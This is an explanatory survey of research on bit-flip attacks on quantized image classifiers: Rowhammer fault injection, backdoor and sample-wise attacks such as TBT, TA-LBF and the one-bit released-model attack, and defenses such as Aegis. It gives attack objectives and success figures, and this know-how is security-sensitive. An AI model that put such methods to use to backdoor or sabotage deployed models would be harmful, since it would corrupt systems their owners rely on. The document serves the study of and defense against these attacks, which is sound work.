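# Tianwei Zhang's co-authored work on bit-flip attacks and defenses for neural networks

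## How flipped memory bits can change a neural network: what was known by early 2023

A bit-flip attack changes a neural network's behaviour by altering a few bits of the model in a device's memory. A neural network computes its answers from weights, which are numbers set during training and held in memory while the model runs. A typical image classifier has millions of them. From 2019 on, researchers showed that an attacker who changes a handful of well-chosen bits can ruin such a model's accuracy, or can make it err on chosen inputs while it works normally on others.

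Tianwei Zhang, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, is a co-author of four papers on bit-flip attacks. *Aegis* (2023), led by Jialai Wang of Tsinghua University, proposed a defense. Tianwei Zhang is the fifth of its nine authors, and the second author, Ziyuan Zhang, is a different person. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023), led by Jianshuo Dong, also of Tsinghua, presented an attack, and Tianwei Zhang is the fourth of its eight authors. He is the last author of two later papers led by Xiaobei Yan of Nanyang. BitHydra presented an attack on language models, and *ObfusBFA* (2025) presented a broader defense.

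### How a device stores a weight

Training produces weights as floating-point numbers. Before deployment, developers often quantize the model to save memory and time: they round each weight to a small integer, here of 8 bits, times a step size Δ that all the weights of one layer share. They get the step size by dividing the layer's largest weight by 127, the largest integer the format allows. Memory holds the integer in two's complement, the usual format for signed whole numbers, in which the top bit counts negatively. For a weight of Q bits, from the top bit b_Q down to b_1, the value is

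$$w = \Delta \cdot \left(-2^{Q-1}\, b_Q + \sum_{i=1}^{Q-1} 2^{\,i-1}\, b_i\right)$$

The byte 00000101 represents 4 + 1 = 5. Flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which represents −128 + 5 = −123. With a step size of 0.01, this changes the weight from 0.05 to −1.23. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change it only to 0.04.

The largest weight in that layer is 1.27, so one flip has turned a nearly negligible weight into one of the largest in magnitude, with the opposite sign. A flip in a classifier's last layer directly changes a class's score. The model computes each class's score by multiplying the previous layer's outputs by that class's weights and adding the products, then picks the class with the highest score. If the altered weight is multiplied by an output of 2, the flip lowers that class's score by 2.56.

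Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found in *DeepHammer* that a single flip in a quantized model caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time, and that 100 random flips lowered a small image classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Floating-point models are more fragile because a flip in a number's exponent can multiply a weight by orders of magnitude, whereas an 8-bit integer stays within its fixed range. An attacker targeting a quantized model therefore has to find the bits that matter and flip those, preferably without flipping any others.

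### Rowhammer and the usual assumptions

Attackers usually flip these bits with Rowhammer. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes it at short intervals. When a program accesses one row of cells repeatedly and rapidly, the electrical disturbance makes cells in neighbouring rows leak faster, and a weak cell can lose its value before the next refresh. The program doesn't need permission to read or write those rows. The model file on disk doesn't change, and a restart generally clears the fault.

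Weak cells are in mostly fixed locations within a memory module, but the locations differ between modules, even those from the same maker. An attacker can flip a given bit of a model only if that bit is stored in a weak cell that flips in the right direction. The demonstrations of this period used ordinary main memory, mostly older DDR3. Rowhammer on graphics-card memory came later.

The attack papers assume that the attacker runs an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on the same machine as the victim's model, as could happen on a shared cloud server. They also assume that he knows the model's architecture and every weight and has a small batch of suitable data, but does not interfere with training. Yao and colleagues defended the assumption about the weights by arguing that many services deploy public pre-trained models, and that attackers can sometimes extract private ones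 through side channels, which are traces such as power use or memory timing. They conceded that attackers may not have this knowledge in every scenario. Assuming such a strong attacker is more useful for testing a defense than for estimating everyday risk.

### Untargeted, backdoor and sample-wise attacks

Wang and colleagues sort the attacks by their goal. An untargeted attack reduces the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing. A backdoor attack makes the model give the attacker's label to any input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. A sample-wise attack makes the model mislabel one chosen, unmodified input. With the last two attacks, the model should still answer correctly on all other inputs, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Some attackers flip bits in the code instead of the weights. *ObfusBFA* notes that one flipped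 bit in a shared software library can corrupt every neural-network application that runs on it.

Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan published the first bit-flip attack on quantized models in 2019, which was untargeted. According to figures that Wang and colleagues cite, flipping 13 of about 93 million bits reduced the ImageNet accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%. ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, so random guessing would also score 0.1%.

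To choose which bit to flip, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each bit, which estimates how strongly the model's error responds to that bit. In each layer, the attacker flips the bit with the largest gradient, records the loss and restores the bit. The attacker then keeps the flip that raised the loss most and repeats the search on the altered model.

Targeted attacks soon followed. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) planted the first backdoor by bit flips alone. It picked the last-layer weights with the most influence on the target class, generated a trigger that drove the matching neurons to high values, and retrained only the chosen weights. It then flipped the bits that differed between the old and new weights, without trying to limit how many there were. *ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) needed fewer flips. It searched all layers for the most sensitive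 group of parameters and then altered one value at a time until the backdoor worked.

Two further attacks do without a trigger. With T-BFA, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, adapted the 2019 search to send whole classes to a wrong label; in their best-known example, every ImageNet picture of a hen came out as a goose. Dong and colleagues count this among the sample-wise attacks because the inputs stay unmodified, although it strikes a class and not a single picture. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, did aim at a single picture. Their attack, TA-LBF, replaces step-by-step search with one optimization problem. Let **b** be the stored bits of the last-layer weights that feed the true class and the target class, and **b̂** the same bits after the attack. The attacker solves

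$$\min_{\hat{b}}\; L_1(\hat{b}) + \lambda L_2(\hat{b}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert b - \hat{b} \rVert_2^2 \le k$$

where every entry of **b̂** is 0 or 1. L₁ falls to zero once the chosen picture's score for the target class is high enough, and its score for the true class low enough, to change the label. L₂ is the ordinary error on a small set of other pictures, and λ sets the balance between the two. For strings of zeros and ones the squared distance simply counts the bits that differ, so k caps the number of flips.

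Optimization problems whose variables must each be 0 or 1 are hard to solve directly. Bai and colleagues instead used two continuous constraints, requiring each entry of the vector to lie between 0 and 1 and the whole vector to lie on a sphere centered at the point whose entries are all ½. Only vectors of zeros and ones satisfy both. Yiming Li and Shu-Tao Xia, two of Bai's co-authors, later worked on the one-bit paper, which uses the same technique.

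All the results below are for ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten classes.

| Attack | Data | Bits flipped | Attack success rate | Accuracy on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT, fewer flips | CIFAR-10 | 84 | 91.9% | 82.3% (91.9% before) |
| TBT, more flips | CIFAR-10 | 413 | 93.2% | 89.1% (91.9% before) |
| ProFlip | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.9% | 90.3% (93.1% before) |
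| T-BFA, hen to goose | ImageNet | 27 | 100% | 59.35% |
| TA-LBF | ImageNet | 7.37 on average | 100% | down by 0.09% |

The success rates measure three different things. For TBT and ProFlip, the rate is the share of test pictures with the trigger that receive the target label. For T-BFA, it is the share of hen pictures labelled as geese, and for TA-LBF, the share of attempts in which the chosen picture gets the chosen label. The attacks differ more in the accuracy column. T-BFA left the model about ten points below an intact ResNet-18, which an attentive owner would notice, while the damage from TA-LBF would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

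### Why the number of flips mattered

Each extra flip needs another weak cell in the right place and more hammering. Bai and colleagues add that this activity may reveal the attacker. Earlier work on Rowhammer had found that a single flip in a victim's memory could take days. The early algorithms ignored these difficulties and assumed the attacker could flip any bit.

Yao and colleagues designed their search to skip every bit that the memory modules at hand could not flip. They carried out the untargeted attack on a real desktop computer, against 12 combinations of model and data for images and speech. Between 2 and 24 flips reduced each model's accuracy to the level of guessing, and the final stage took minutes. However, their memory was very prone to faults. In a calculation that kept only one in a thousand of its weak cells, the attack succeeded on two of four models but fell short on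 the other two.

Researchers drew two working limits from this study. The first was that an attacker could flip roughly 24 bits at most; Wang and colleagues write that DeepHammer "sets 24 bits as the maximum number". The second was that an attacker could normally flip only one bit in each 4 KB of memory, the size of a standard memory page. Dong and colleagues thought several flips close together were possible, but extremely time-consuming and less likely to succeed.

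The evidence for both limits is weaker than their later use suggests. In the original experiments, 24 was the largest number of flips that any model required, not a hardware limit. The limit of one flip per page came from the implementation, and Yao and colleagues planned to go beyond it. Both limits were accepted at the time, and the arguments in the 2023 papers depend on them.

The placement limit was much the more restrictive of the two for targeted attacks. TBT changes only weights that feed the target class. ResNet-18 has 512 of these, one byte each, so they fit in one page or at most straddle two, and the limit ruled out 413 flips among them. ProFlip's 12 flips were under the ceiling of 24, but they all fell within two weights, five bits in one and seven in the other. TA-LBF works on the weights of two classes, about a kilobyte in all, so it could make at most four flips when it needed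 seven or eight. If the belief about pages was right, none of these three attacks could have been carried out as published.

### The defenses available

One of the two main defenses was to check the integrity of the stored model. HashTAG, for example, computes a short signature of the weights before deployment and compares it with fresh signatures while the model runs. It detects both targeted and untargeted attacks, with almost no false alarms. Error-correcting memory also checks stored data, but in hardware, and can correct one wrong bit in a 64-bit word or detect two.

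Wang and colleagues, who were arguing for a different kind of defense, objected that the signature check slows the model down and needs a trustworthy program running all the time on a machine that the attacker shares. The check also detects damage without repairing it. Many small devices lack error-correcting memory, and other researchers had already got Rowhammer flips past it. Guarding only the most dangerous bits didn't work either when Yao and colleagues simulated it. In each of ten rounds, they protected the bits they had just found, and the search kept finding others that did nearly as much harm.

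The other approach was to make the model itself tolerate flips, and its leading form was weight binarization. Developers train the network so that most or all of its weights are either −1 or +1, and one variant restricts the signals between layers in the same way. No flip can then produce an unusually large weight, and in published results an untargeted attacker needs 40 to 300 times as many flips. Binarization requires full retraining and reduces accuracy somewhat. It was designed and tested against untargeted attacks, and Wang and colleagues found that it can make targeted attacks easier.

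## Aegis: a defense that lets the model answer from randomly chosen layers

Binarization was designed to stop untargeted attacks, and Wang and colleagues showed that it is weak against targeted ones. With 50 flips, TBT planted a backdoor in an undefended VGG16, a standard image classifier, that worked on 71.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures carrying the trigger. In the binarized version, the backdoor worked on 90.4%. In another comparison, TBT needed 206 flips on an ordinary model and 50 on its binarized version to reach a similar success rate.

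TBT did better on the binarized model in five of eight combinations of model and dataset, and worse in three. The sample-wise attack TA-LBF gained more consistently. It succeeded in 52% to 81% of attempts on the four undefended VGG16 models, and in at least 98% once they were binarized. Wang and colleagues do not explain these results.

Evidence that binarization serves its original purpose is also mixed. *RA-BNN* (2021), the variant that also binarizes the signals between layers, reported that an ImageNet model kept about 37% accuracy after 5,000 flips. But flipping a binary weight still reverses its sign, and *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that three such flips reduced a binarized ResNet-18's accuracy by 61%, and five reduced it by 90%. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), Abumandour, Ramichetty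 and colleagues report that binarization raises the average number of flips the 2019 untargeted attack needs on a small ResNet from 28 to 541. But it leaves a few small groups of high-precision numbers unchanged, and their own attack targets those.

Wang and colleagues designed Aegis to fill a gap in defenses against targeted attacks. They aim "to increase the attack cost rather than totally preventing" attacks, since an attacker who can flip enough bits will defeat any such defense. They also wanted a defense that leaves the original weights unchanged, runs as ordinary software on any hardware and reduces accuracy only slightly. They assume that the attacker knows the model and every detail of Aegis except the random numbers it generates while running.

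### How Aegis works

A deep network normally passes every input through all its layers. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached small internal classifiers to several hidden layers, so that the model could stop at the first one that was confident enough. A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class. They wanted to understand and remedy what they call overthinking, which happens when a network reaches the right answer before its last layer and the remaining layers waste computation or even make the answer wrong. They found that networks often overthink. On CIFAR-10, stopping early could more than halve the average computation per input without losing accuracy.

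They also tried early exits on a VGG16 whose backdoor, planted during training, sent 98% of triggered pictures to the attacker's class. The fourth of the model's six internal classifiers still labelled 87% of those pictures correctly, but the final classifier labelled only 12% correctly, so the backdoor took effect mostly in the last layers. With early exits switched on, many pictures were classified before reaching those layers, and the attacker's success rate fell to 17%.

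TBT and TA-LBF flip bits only in the last layer, so the same idea should work against them. Aegis starts from this design. The developer freezes the model and trains an internal classifier for each hidden layer. Each classifier has one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. Training the classifiers is three to eight times faster than training the whole model.

Aegis then makes the exit unpredictable. For each input x, it draws a random set S of q exits, which may include the model's own final classifier. It answers from the earliest exit in the set whose confidence passes a threshold τ:

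$$i^{*} = \min\{\, i \in S \;:\; \max_j C_i^{(j)}(x) > \tau \,\}$$

Here C_i^{(j)}(x) is the probability that exit i gives to class j. If no exit in the set is confident enough, the model uses the deepest one's prediction. Wang and colleagues used thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95 and drew three to five exits.

Suppose a model has 15 exits and q is 3. The final classifier is a candidate for only 20% of inputs, and it answers those only if neither of the other two candidates is confident. Damage confined to the last layer can therefore affect at most 20% of inputs, and the same limit applies to any other single exit. Drawing fewer exits makes the choice harder to predict, but it also raises the chance that none of them is confident, which lowers accuracy.

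Random exits give less protection when the attacker damages a hidden layer, because the damage carries forward to every later exit. Aegis prepares the internal classifiers for this with robustness training. The developer copies the model, computes the gradient of the classification error with respect to every stored bit, and flips the bits with the largest gradients. After several rounds, with fresh gradients each time, the copy resembles a model under attack. Each internal classifier then learns from both versions by minimizing

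$$\mathcal{L}_i = L_{ce}\big(C_i(F_i(x)),\, y\big) + L_{ce}\big(C_i(\hat{F}_i(x)),\, y\big)$$

where F_i(x) is the output of layer i in the intact model, F̂_i(x) is the same layer's output in the damaged copy, y is the correct label and L_ce is cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error. The classifier learns to give the right answer from damaged signals as well as clean ones. The search for bits uses only clean pictures and knows nothing of the attacker's trigger or target class.

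### Results with 50 flips

Wang and colleagues tested ResNet32 and the larger VGG16 on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), STL-10 (ten classes of larger images) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). Each attack could flip up to 50 bits, about twice the accepted limit of 24. As in the attacks' own papers, the success rate for TBT and ProFlip is the share of images with the trigger that get the attacker's label. For TA-LBF, it is the share of 1,000 chosen images that get that label.

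They also redesigned each attack with Aegis in mind. The adaptive version of TBT adds every internal classifier to the attacker's objective:

$$\mathcal{L}^{*}_{TBT} = \mathcal{L}_{TBT} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L_{ce}\big(C_i(x),\, y\big) + L_{ce}\big(C_i(x+\delta),\, t\big) \Big]$$

The first term in the sum keeps exit i correct on clean pictures, and the second makes it output the target label t when the picture carries the trigger δ. The attacker now has to flip bits in the last layer of every internal classifier as well as in the last layer of the model itself. With 15 exits, a budget of 50 flips comes to about three per exit.

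The table gives success rates for ResNet32 on CIFAR-10. "Fixed exits" means Kaya and colleagues' design with the same classifiers and threshold, but without the random draw or robustness training.

| Attack | Undefended | Fixed exits | Aegis | Fixed exits, adaptive attack | Aegis, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT (backdoor) | 70.7% | 16.3% | 19.9% | 37.2% | 31.1% |
| TA-LBF (sample-wise) | 100% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
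| ProFlip (backdoor) | 96.9% | 47.3% | 19.8% | 74.2% | 38.4% |

Fixed exits are enough against an attacker who flips last-layer bits without knowing about the defense, and in that setting they did slightly better than Aegis against both TBT and TA-LBF. Once the attacker adapts, TA-LBF succeeds against fixed exits in 99.1% of attempts. On a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100, more than three quarters of the inputs left through three of the fixed exits, so an attacker could concentrate on those. Aegis spread the same inputs almost evenly across exits. Adaptive attacks had a lower success rate against Aegis in all 24 comparisons, which is the best evidence for choosing exits at random. Adaptive TA-LBF still succeeded in 60.8% of attempts against Aegis on the ResNet32 trained on CIFAR-10.

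In the abstract, Wang and colleagues describe Aegis as "reducing attack success rate by 5-10×". This is roughly true, but only for attackers who have not adapted to the defense. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset, their success rate fell from 80% to 17% for TBT (about 4.6×), from 81% to 10% for TA-LBF (about 8.5×) and from 88% to 22% for ProFlip (about 4×). Under adaptive attack, the averages were 41%, 31% and 37% respectively, reductions of only 2 to 2.6×. Wang and colleagues also write that Aegis keeps the success rate of adaptive TBT below 40% in most cases, but their results show this in four cases out of eight.

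Aegis randomly picks new exits for every query, so an attacker who can submit the same triggered picture repeatedly may get the wanted label on a later try. These experiments did not measure the effect of repeated queries. If an attack succeeds on 30% of queries, a system that allows unlimited attempts is much less protected than one that an attacker can query only once.

Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive ProFlip restricted to the first three hidden layers, where damage reaches nearly every exit. It succeeded 23% to 52% of the time and beat the ordinary adaptive version in six of eight cases. But it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 6 to 28 points, compared with about 2 for the original ProFlip. An owner who monitors accuracy would probably notice the larger drops.

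### More flips, and a test on real memory

Aegis aims to make attacks harder, so it matters how quickly its protection weakens as the attacker flips more bits. Wang and colleagues tested this on only one of the eight combinations of model and dataset, VGG16 on CIFAR-100, raising the budget to 500 flips. The non-adaptive versions of TBT and TA-LBF had success rates below 13% against Aegis. ProFlip's rose to 58.3%, whereas against fixed exits it reached almost 100% after 200 to 300 flips. Under adaptive attack, success rates were again lowest against Aegis at every budget.

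To measure the robustness training's contribution, they removed it and repeated the ProFlip attack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet32, random exits alone cut the attack's success rate from 96.9% to 24.1%, and adding the training cut it to 19.8%. Across all eight combinations, the training lowered the success rate by 2 to 13 percentage points for the ordinary attack and 4 to 18 for the adaptive one. Random exits therefore account for most of the protection, although the training matters more against an attacker who knows about them.

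They also attacked a ResNet32 trained on Tiny-ImageNet in the memory of a real computer. With ten Rowhammer flips, TBT had a success rate of 77.8% on the undefended model and 2.0% on the model with Aegis. All ten flips were in the model's original last layer, so the test confirms the result only for the non-adaptive attack. Each flip took tens to hundreds of seconds, and the researchers estimate that 50 flips would take several hours.

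The hardware test also weakens the case for a limit of one flip per memory page, which had seemed to rule out last-layer attacks such as TBT. The ten bits were all within the 256 bytes that hold the 256 weights feeding a single class. Wang and colleagues flipped them with an earlier technique that can flip several bits in one page.

Aegis also helped against untargeted attacks, which it was not designed to stop. The number of flips needed to reduce a model to guessing rose by a factor of 2 to 38, for example from 20 to 96 for ResNet32 on CIFAR-10. With Aegis, the attacker needed more than 24 flips in all eight cases, up from three without it.

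### What it costs

Aegis lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.3 to 2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 11 for weight binarization. It also made the models faster, because they answer most inputs before reaching the final layer. On two small computers, a Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, the average answer took 46% to 59% of the original time.

The extra classifiers increase memory use by a proportion that depends heavily on the model. On CIFAR-10, ResNet32 grew from 1.9 to 6.1 MB, and VGG16 from 58.3 to 65.6 MB. *DeepNcode* (2024), which proposes a rival defense that encodes the weights, puts the overhead of Aegis at three to four times the model size, compared with 50% to 125% more memory for its own method. The Aegis estimate fits ResNet32, but VGG16 grew by only 13%.

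Aegis also doesn't work on networks compiled into stand-alone programs. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) notes that the compilers used for this do not support randomized exits. Aegis is independent of the hardware, as its designers intended, but it needs software that can choose a different path through the network for each input.

### An outside test by students

Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024), four students at the University of Toronto, examined Aegis for a course in *An Empirical Study of Aegis*. They trained the internal classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier to classify than the original datasets. They used ResNet32 and VGG16, each with its main layers trained on either MNIST or CIFAR-10.

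They reported three weaknesses: lower accuracy on disturbed pictures, lower accuracy on adversarial examples and less evenly spread exits. They disturbed pictures by rotating, shifting, blurring or otherwise altering them without changing the correct label. Robustness training lowered accuracy on these pictures in three of four models, by 5 to 10 points, and raised it by 13 in the fourth. Compared with the undefended MNIST models, full Aegis lost about 4 points on VGG16 but gained 5 on ResNet32.

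Training the internal classifiers on disturbed pictures instead gave much higher accuracy on such pictures, which is unsurprising because the test used nearly the same disturbances. It also gave lower ProFlip success rates than robustness training in all four models, at 11% to 13% compared with 13% to 22%. This second result is more interesting because ordinary data augmentation is simpler than simulating bit flips.

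Adversarial examples are pictures with small, calculated changes that push a model towards a wrong answer. Aegis was not built to stop them, because they do not change the model's weights. With changes of medium strength, full Aegis scored 86% on the ResNet32 trained on MNIST and 76% on the VGG16, compared with 95% and 93% for the undefended models. Training on disturbed pictures scored 93% and 87%, again better than robustness training.

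Inputs tended to leave through early exits, especially in ResNet32. The selection rule makes this likely on easy data, because the earliest candidate always answers if every exit is confident. In that case, with 15 exits and three candidates, one of the first five exits answers 74% of the time, and the final classifier never does. Saragih and colleagues concluded that an attacker who knows the type of data would have an easier time.

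The study has some value as an independent check, and the argument about early exits holds regardless of who makes it. Its numbers are weaker evidence because they come from coursework that tested on a single easy dataset and did not report how much results varied between runs. The students called for tests on other datasets. The only bit-flip attack they tried was ProFlip, which is non-adaptive, so they did not show that an attacker could exploit the uneven exits.

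Wang and colleagues' tuning rules address much of the objection about exits. They advise developers to choose τ and q on clean training data so that exits are evenly spread and accuracy stays high, and they warn that a low threshold with many candidates would make most inputs exit at shallow layers. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet32, moderate changes within these rules moved success rates by only about two points. With easy data, a developer could set q to 1, which makes the exits exactly uniform, and would lose little accuracy if the early classifiers are already good. The rules don't address the losses on disturbed pictures and adversarial examples, because they are based only on accuracy on clean pictures.

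## "One-bit Flip is All You Need": a released model that is one bit away from malicious

The attacks described so far start from a model that someone else trained honestly. In their paper for the 2023 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker also controls training. The attacker prepares a model that works normally but differs by only a bit or so from a malicious one, gives it to the victim, and flips the remaining bit once the model is running.

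The method involves three models. The attacker starts with the original model, which is either downloaded or trained in the usual way. The victim receives the released model, which looks harmless. Flipping bits in memory turns the released model into the flipped model, which gives one chosen image the attacker's label, so the attack is sample-wise.

Dong and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could get this control. He could be an insider who trains models for a company, which then checks and deploys them, or he could publish the model on a public site such as Hugging Face. In both cases he knows every weight because he set it, whereas earlier attack papers had to assume that the attacker knew the weights. He still has to run a program on the victim's machine, which may be harder for a stranger who can't choose who downloads the model.

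The victim must also deploy the quantized weights as released. Dong and colleagues argue that this is common because users who quantize a model themselves can't be sure it will stay accurate, service providers often make the choice for them, and large open models usually come already quantized.

### Why preparation saves flips

Suppose the model scores a picture 8 points higher for its correct class than for the attacker's target class. One of the target class's weights has a step size of 0.01, and the activation it multiplies (the output of a neuron in the previous layer) is 2. Flipping the weight's bit worth 64 from 0 to 1 adds 64 steps, or 0.64, to the weight and 1.28 to the target class's score. Six such flips in similar weights would add only 7.68, so the attacker needs seven.

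If the lead were only 1.0, a single flip would overturn it. Before release, the attacker can edit the model file directly, so he can change as many bits as he likes without Rowhammer. He can use those changes to shrink the lead to 1.0 and leave one flip for later. The hard part is doing this without spoiling the model's answers on other pictures.

### The objective

Dong and colleagues change only the last-layer weights that feed two classes, the picture's correct class s and the target class t. In ResNet-18, these are 1,024 of about 11 million weights. Let **b** be the bits of these weights in the released model and **b̂** the same bits in the flipped model. Both models keep the original model's other weights.

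The first requirement is that the flipped model mislabels the chosen picture x\*. Writing p_i for the score of class i, the loss for this is

$$\mathcal{L}_m(\hat b) = \max\big(m - p_t(x^{*};\hat b),\,0\big) + \max\big(p_s(x^{*};\hat b) - p_t(x^{*};\hat b),\,0\big)$$

where m is a threshold set a margin k above the competing classes' scores. The loss falls to zero once the target's score exceeds both the threshold and the correct class's score. A second loss, L_i(**b**), swaps the roles of s and t so that the released model labels the same picture correctly.

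Both models must also stay accurate. The loss L_b(**b**, **b̂**) is the sum of their average classification errors on a small set of ordinary pictures, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet. Finally, the squared distance between the two bit vectors counts the flips left for the victim's memory. The full problem is

$$\min_{b,\hat b}\; \mathcal{L}_b(b,\hat b) + \lambda_1\big(\mathcal{L}_m(\hat b)+\mathcal{L}_i(b)\big) + \lambda_2 \lVert b-\hat b\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad b,\hat b \in \{0,1\}^{n}$$

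where n is the number of adjustable bits in each model, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the different aims. TA-LBF, the earlier attack on single pictures, also limited the distance between two bit vectors, but its starting vector was fixed. Here the attacker can move both. Nothing in the objective penalizes the distance from the original model, so the pair can settle wherever a harmless and a malicious model lie close together.

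### Solving it with ADMM

Every unknown must be 0 or 1, which makes this a binary integer program. An 8-bit ResNet-18 has 8,192 adjustable bits in each of the two models, far too many to try every combination. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work either, because it needs variables that can change a little at a time.

Dong and colleagues therefore reuse TA-LBF's two continuous constraints, a box and a sphere:

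$$\{0,1\}^n = [0,1]^n \,\cap\, \Big\{\,b : \big\lVert b-\tfrac{1}{2}\big\rVert_2^2 = \tfrac{n}{4}\Big\}$$

An entry between 0 and 1 is at most ½ away from ½, so it adds at most ¼ to the squared distance. The total reaches n/4 only if every entry adds the full ¼, which means every entry is 0 or 1.

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) handles the two constraints separately. It gives each bit vector two helper copies, one in the box and one on the sphere, and penalizes any disagreement between the vector and its copies. One round runs as follows:

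1. Keep the released model fixed and take three small gradient steps on the flipped model's bits.
2. Update the flipped model's copies. Clipping every entry to the range from 0 to 1 puts one copy in the box, and rescaling the other's distance from the center puts it on the sphere.
3. Keep the new flipped model fixed, and do the same for the released model and its copies.
4. Add each remaining disagreement to a running total, the multiplier, which pushes harder against it in the next round. Raise the penalty by 1%, up to a ceiling.

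Early in the optimization, the bits can take fractional values, but the growing penalty forces them towards 0 or 1. Throughout, a step that makes the flipped model more malicious also moves the released model closer to it through the distance term, and the next step moves the released model back to the correct label.

The search runs for at most 2,000 rounds. Of the pairs it produces, the attacker keeps the closest one in which the released model gives the correct label and the flipped model gives the target label. The search took 15 to 77 seconds on average, depending on the model.

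### One flip on average

Dong and colleagues repeated the attack on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures in each of eight settings. They prepared a separate pair of models for each picture, so the attacker has to choose the target picture before releasing the model. The attack success rate is the share of pictures for which the search found an acceptable pair.

| Data and model | Weights | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the flip | Success rate | Bits from original to flipped | Bits from released to flipped |
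|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 95.37% | 92.06% | 100% | 47.97 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4-bit | 92.53% | 89.08% | 100% | 37.51 | 1.18 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 8-bit | 93.64% | 89.03% | 100% | 11.84 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4-bit | 91.94% | 88.01% | 100% | 6.37 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 8-bit | 73.14% | 72.89% | 99.5% | 5.75 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4-bit | 70.46% | 70.07% | 99.8% | 6.67 | 1.02 |
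| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 8-bit | 74.16% | 74.09% | 100% | 68.37 | 1.15 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 4-bit | 73.96% | 73.92% | 100% | 61.78 | 1.12 |

The two models in a pair must differ by at least one bit, so an average of 1.18 means at least 82% of the successful attempts needed exactly one flip. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average ranged from 1.17 flips for the easiest pairs of classes to 1.94 for the hardest.

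The attack doesn't reduce the total number of bits changed. The flipped 8-bit ResNet-18 differs from the original by about 48 bits, whereas T-BFA, which Dong and colleagues adapted to single pictures, needed 38. The attack needs few flips after release because the attacker makes nearly all the changes beforehand. For the 8-bit VGG-16, the attacker changes about 11 bits before release and one afterwards.

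Preparing the model matters much more than the particular optimization method, because other attacks gain just as much from a prepared model. T-BFA needed an average of 1.01 flips on the released 8-bit ResNet-18. Dong and colleagues also built versions of the older attacks that prepare the model first, and tested them on the 8-bit VGG-16. T-BFA again needed 1.01 flips and always succeeded, with accuracy about one point lower than the new method's. A version of TA-LBF that searched over its settings kept accuracy 1.5 points higher, but it succeeded 97% of the time and took 14 times as long.

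On ImageNet the attack lowers accuracy by less than half a point, which an owner would hardly notice. The drop is larger on CIFAR-10, where the released VGG-16 scores 92.4%, about a point below the original, and the flip lowers that to 89.0%. The flip is meant to mislabel one picture, but it also makes the model wrong on roughly 340 more of the 10,000 test pictures. The victim never sees the original model and so can't notice the first drop, but regular accuracy tests could reveal the second.

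Attacking several chosen pictures at once is harder. For this experiment, Dong and colleagues let the search alter the whole last layer, and the figures match the 8-bit VGG-16. With two pictures, the attack needed 2.1 flips and left accuracy at 85.4%. With four, it needed 6.2 flips, succeeded 96% of the time and left accuracy at 75.6%. The last layer's 5,120 one-byte weights fit in two or three memory pages, so six flips would exceed the limit of one per page. Dong and colleagues use that limit to argue that earlier attacks are impractical.

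### Defenses

Dong and colleagues calculated which bit to change and measured the effect without flipping any bits in real memory. They relied on earlier work for the claim that Rowhammer can flip one chosen bit. They also tested whether a cautious victim could detect or disarm the released model before using it.

Dong and colleagues tested the released models with DF-TND, which looks for backdoors by altering images to increase neuron activation and measuring how much the class scores rise. It flagged none of 100 released models in any of the eight settings. This is weak evidence of stealth, because the released model contains no backdoor for DF-TND to find. They expected the result and knew of no detector designed for sample-wise attacks.

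Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on the victim's own data, worked better. After 5,000 training steps on 128 ordinary pictures, the planned flip still succeeded in 51% of cases for the 8-bit VGG-16, 32% for the 8-bit ResNet-18, and 26% and 21% for their 4-bit versions. Where it failed, other attacks could succeed with few flips. TA-LBF needed three to five on average, compared with 30 to 73 on the original models. But those attacks calculate gradients from the current weights, which the attacker no longer knows if the victim has fine-tuned the model in private.

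Dong and colleagues write that they found no effective defense. They advise users to accept models only from trusted sources and to monitor them in use. They did not test Aegis, whose random exits would probably make a flip in the last layer less effective if the victim added the internal classifiers. But an attacker who supplied those classifiers could prepare them for the attack too.

Yedi Zhang (National University of Singapore), Huang and colleagues (2025) later tried to prove that no dangerous flip exists. Their paper, *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, cites the one-bit attack as a reason to assume, by default, an attacker who alters a single parameter. Their tool, BFAVerifier, replaces a vulnerable weight with the range of values that a flip could give it and calculates bounds on the model's outputs. If the bounds are too loose to show whether a dangerous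 flip exists, it passes an exact version of the problem to a standard solver.

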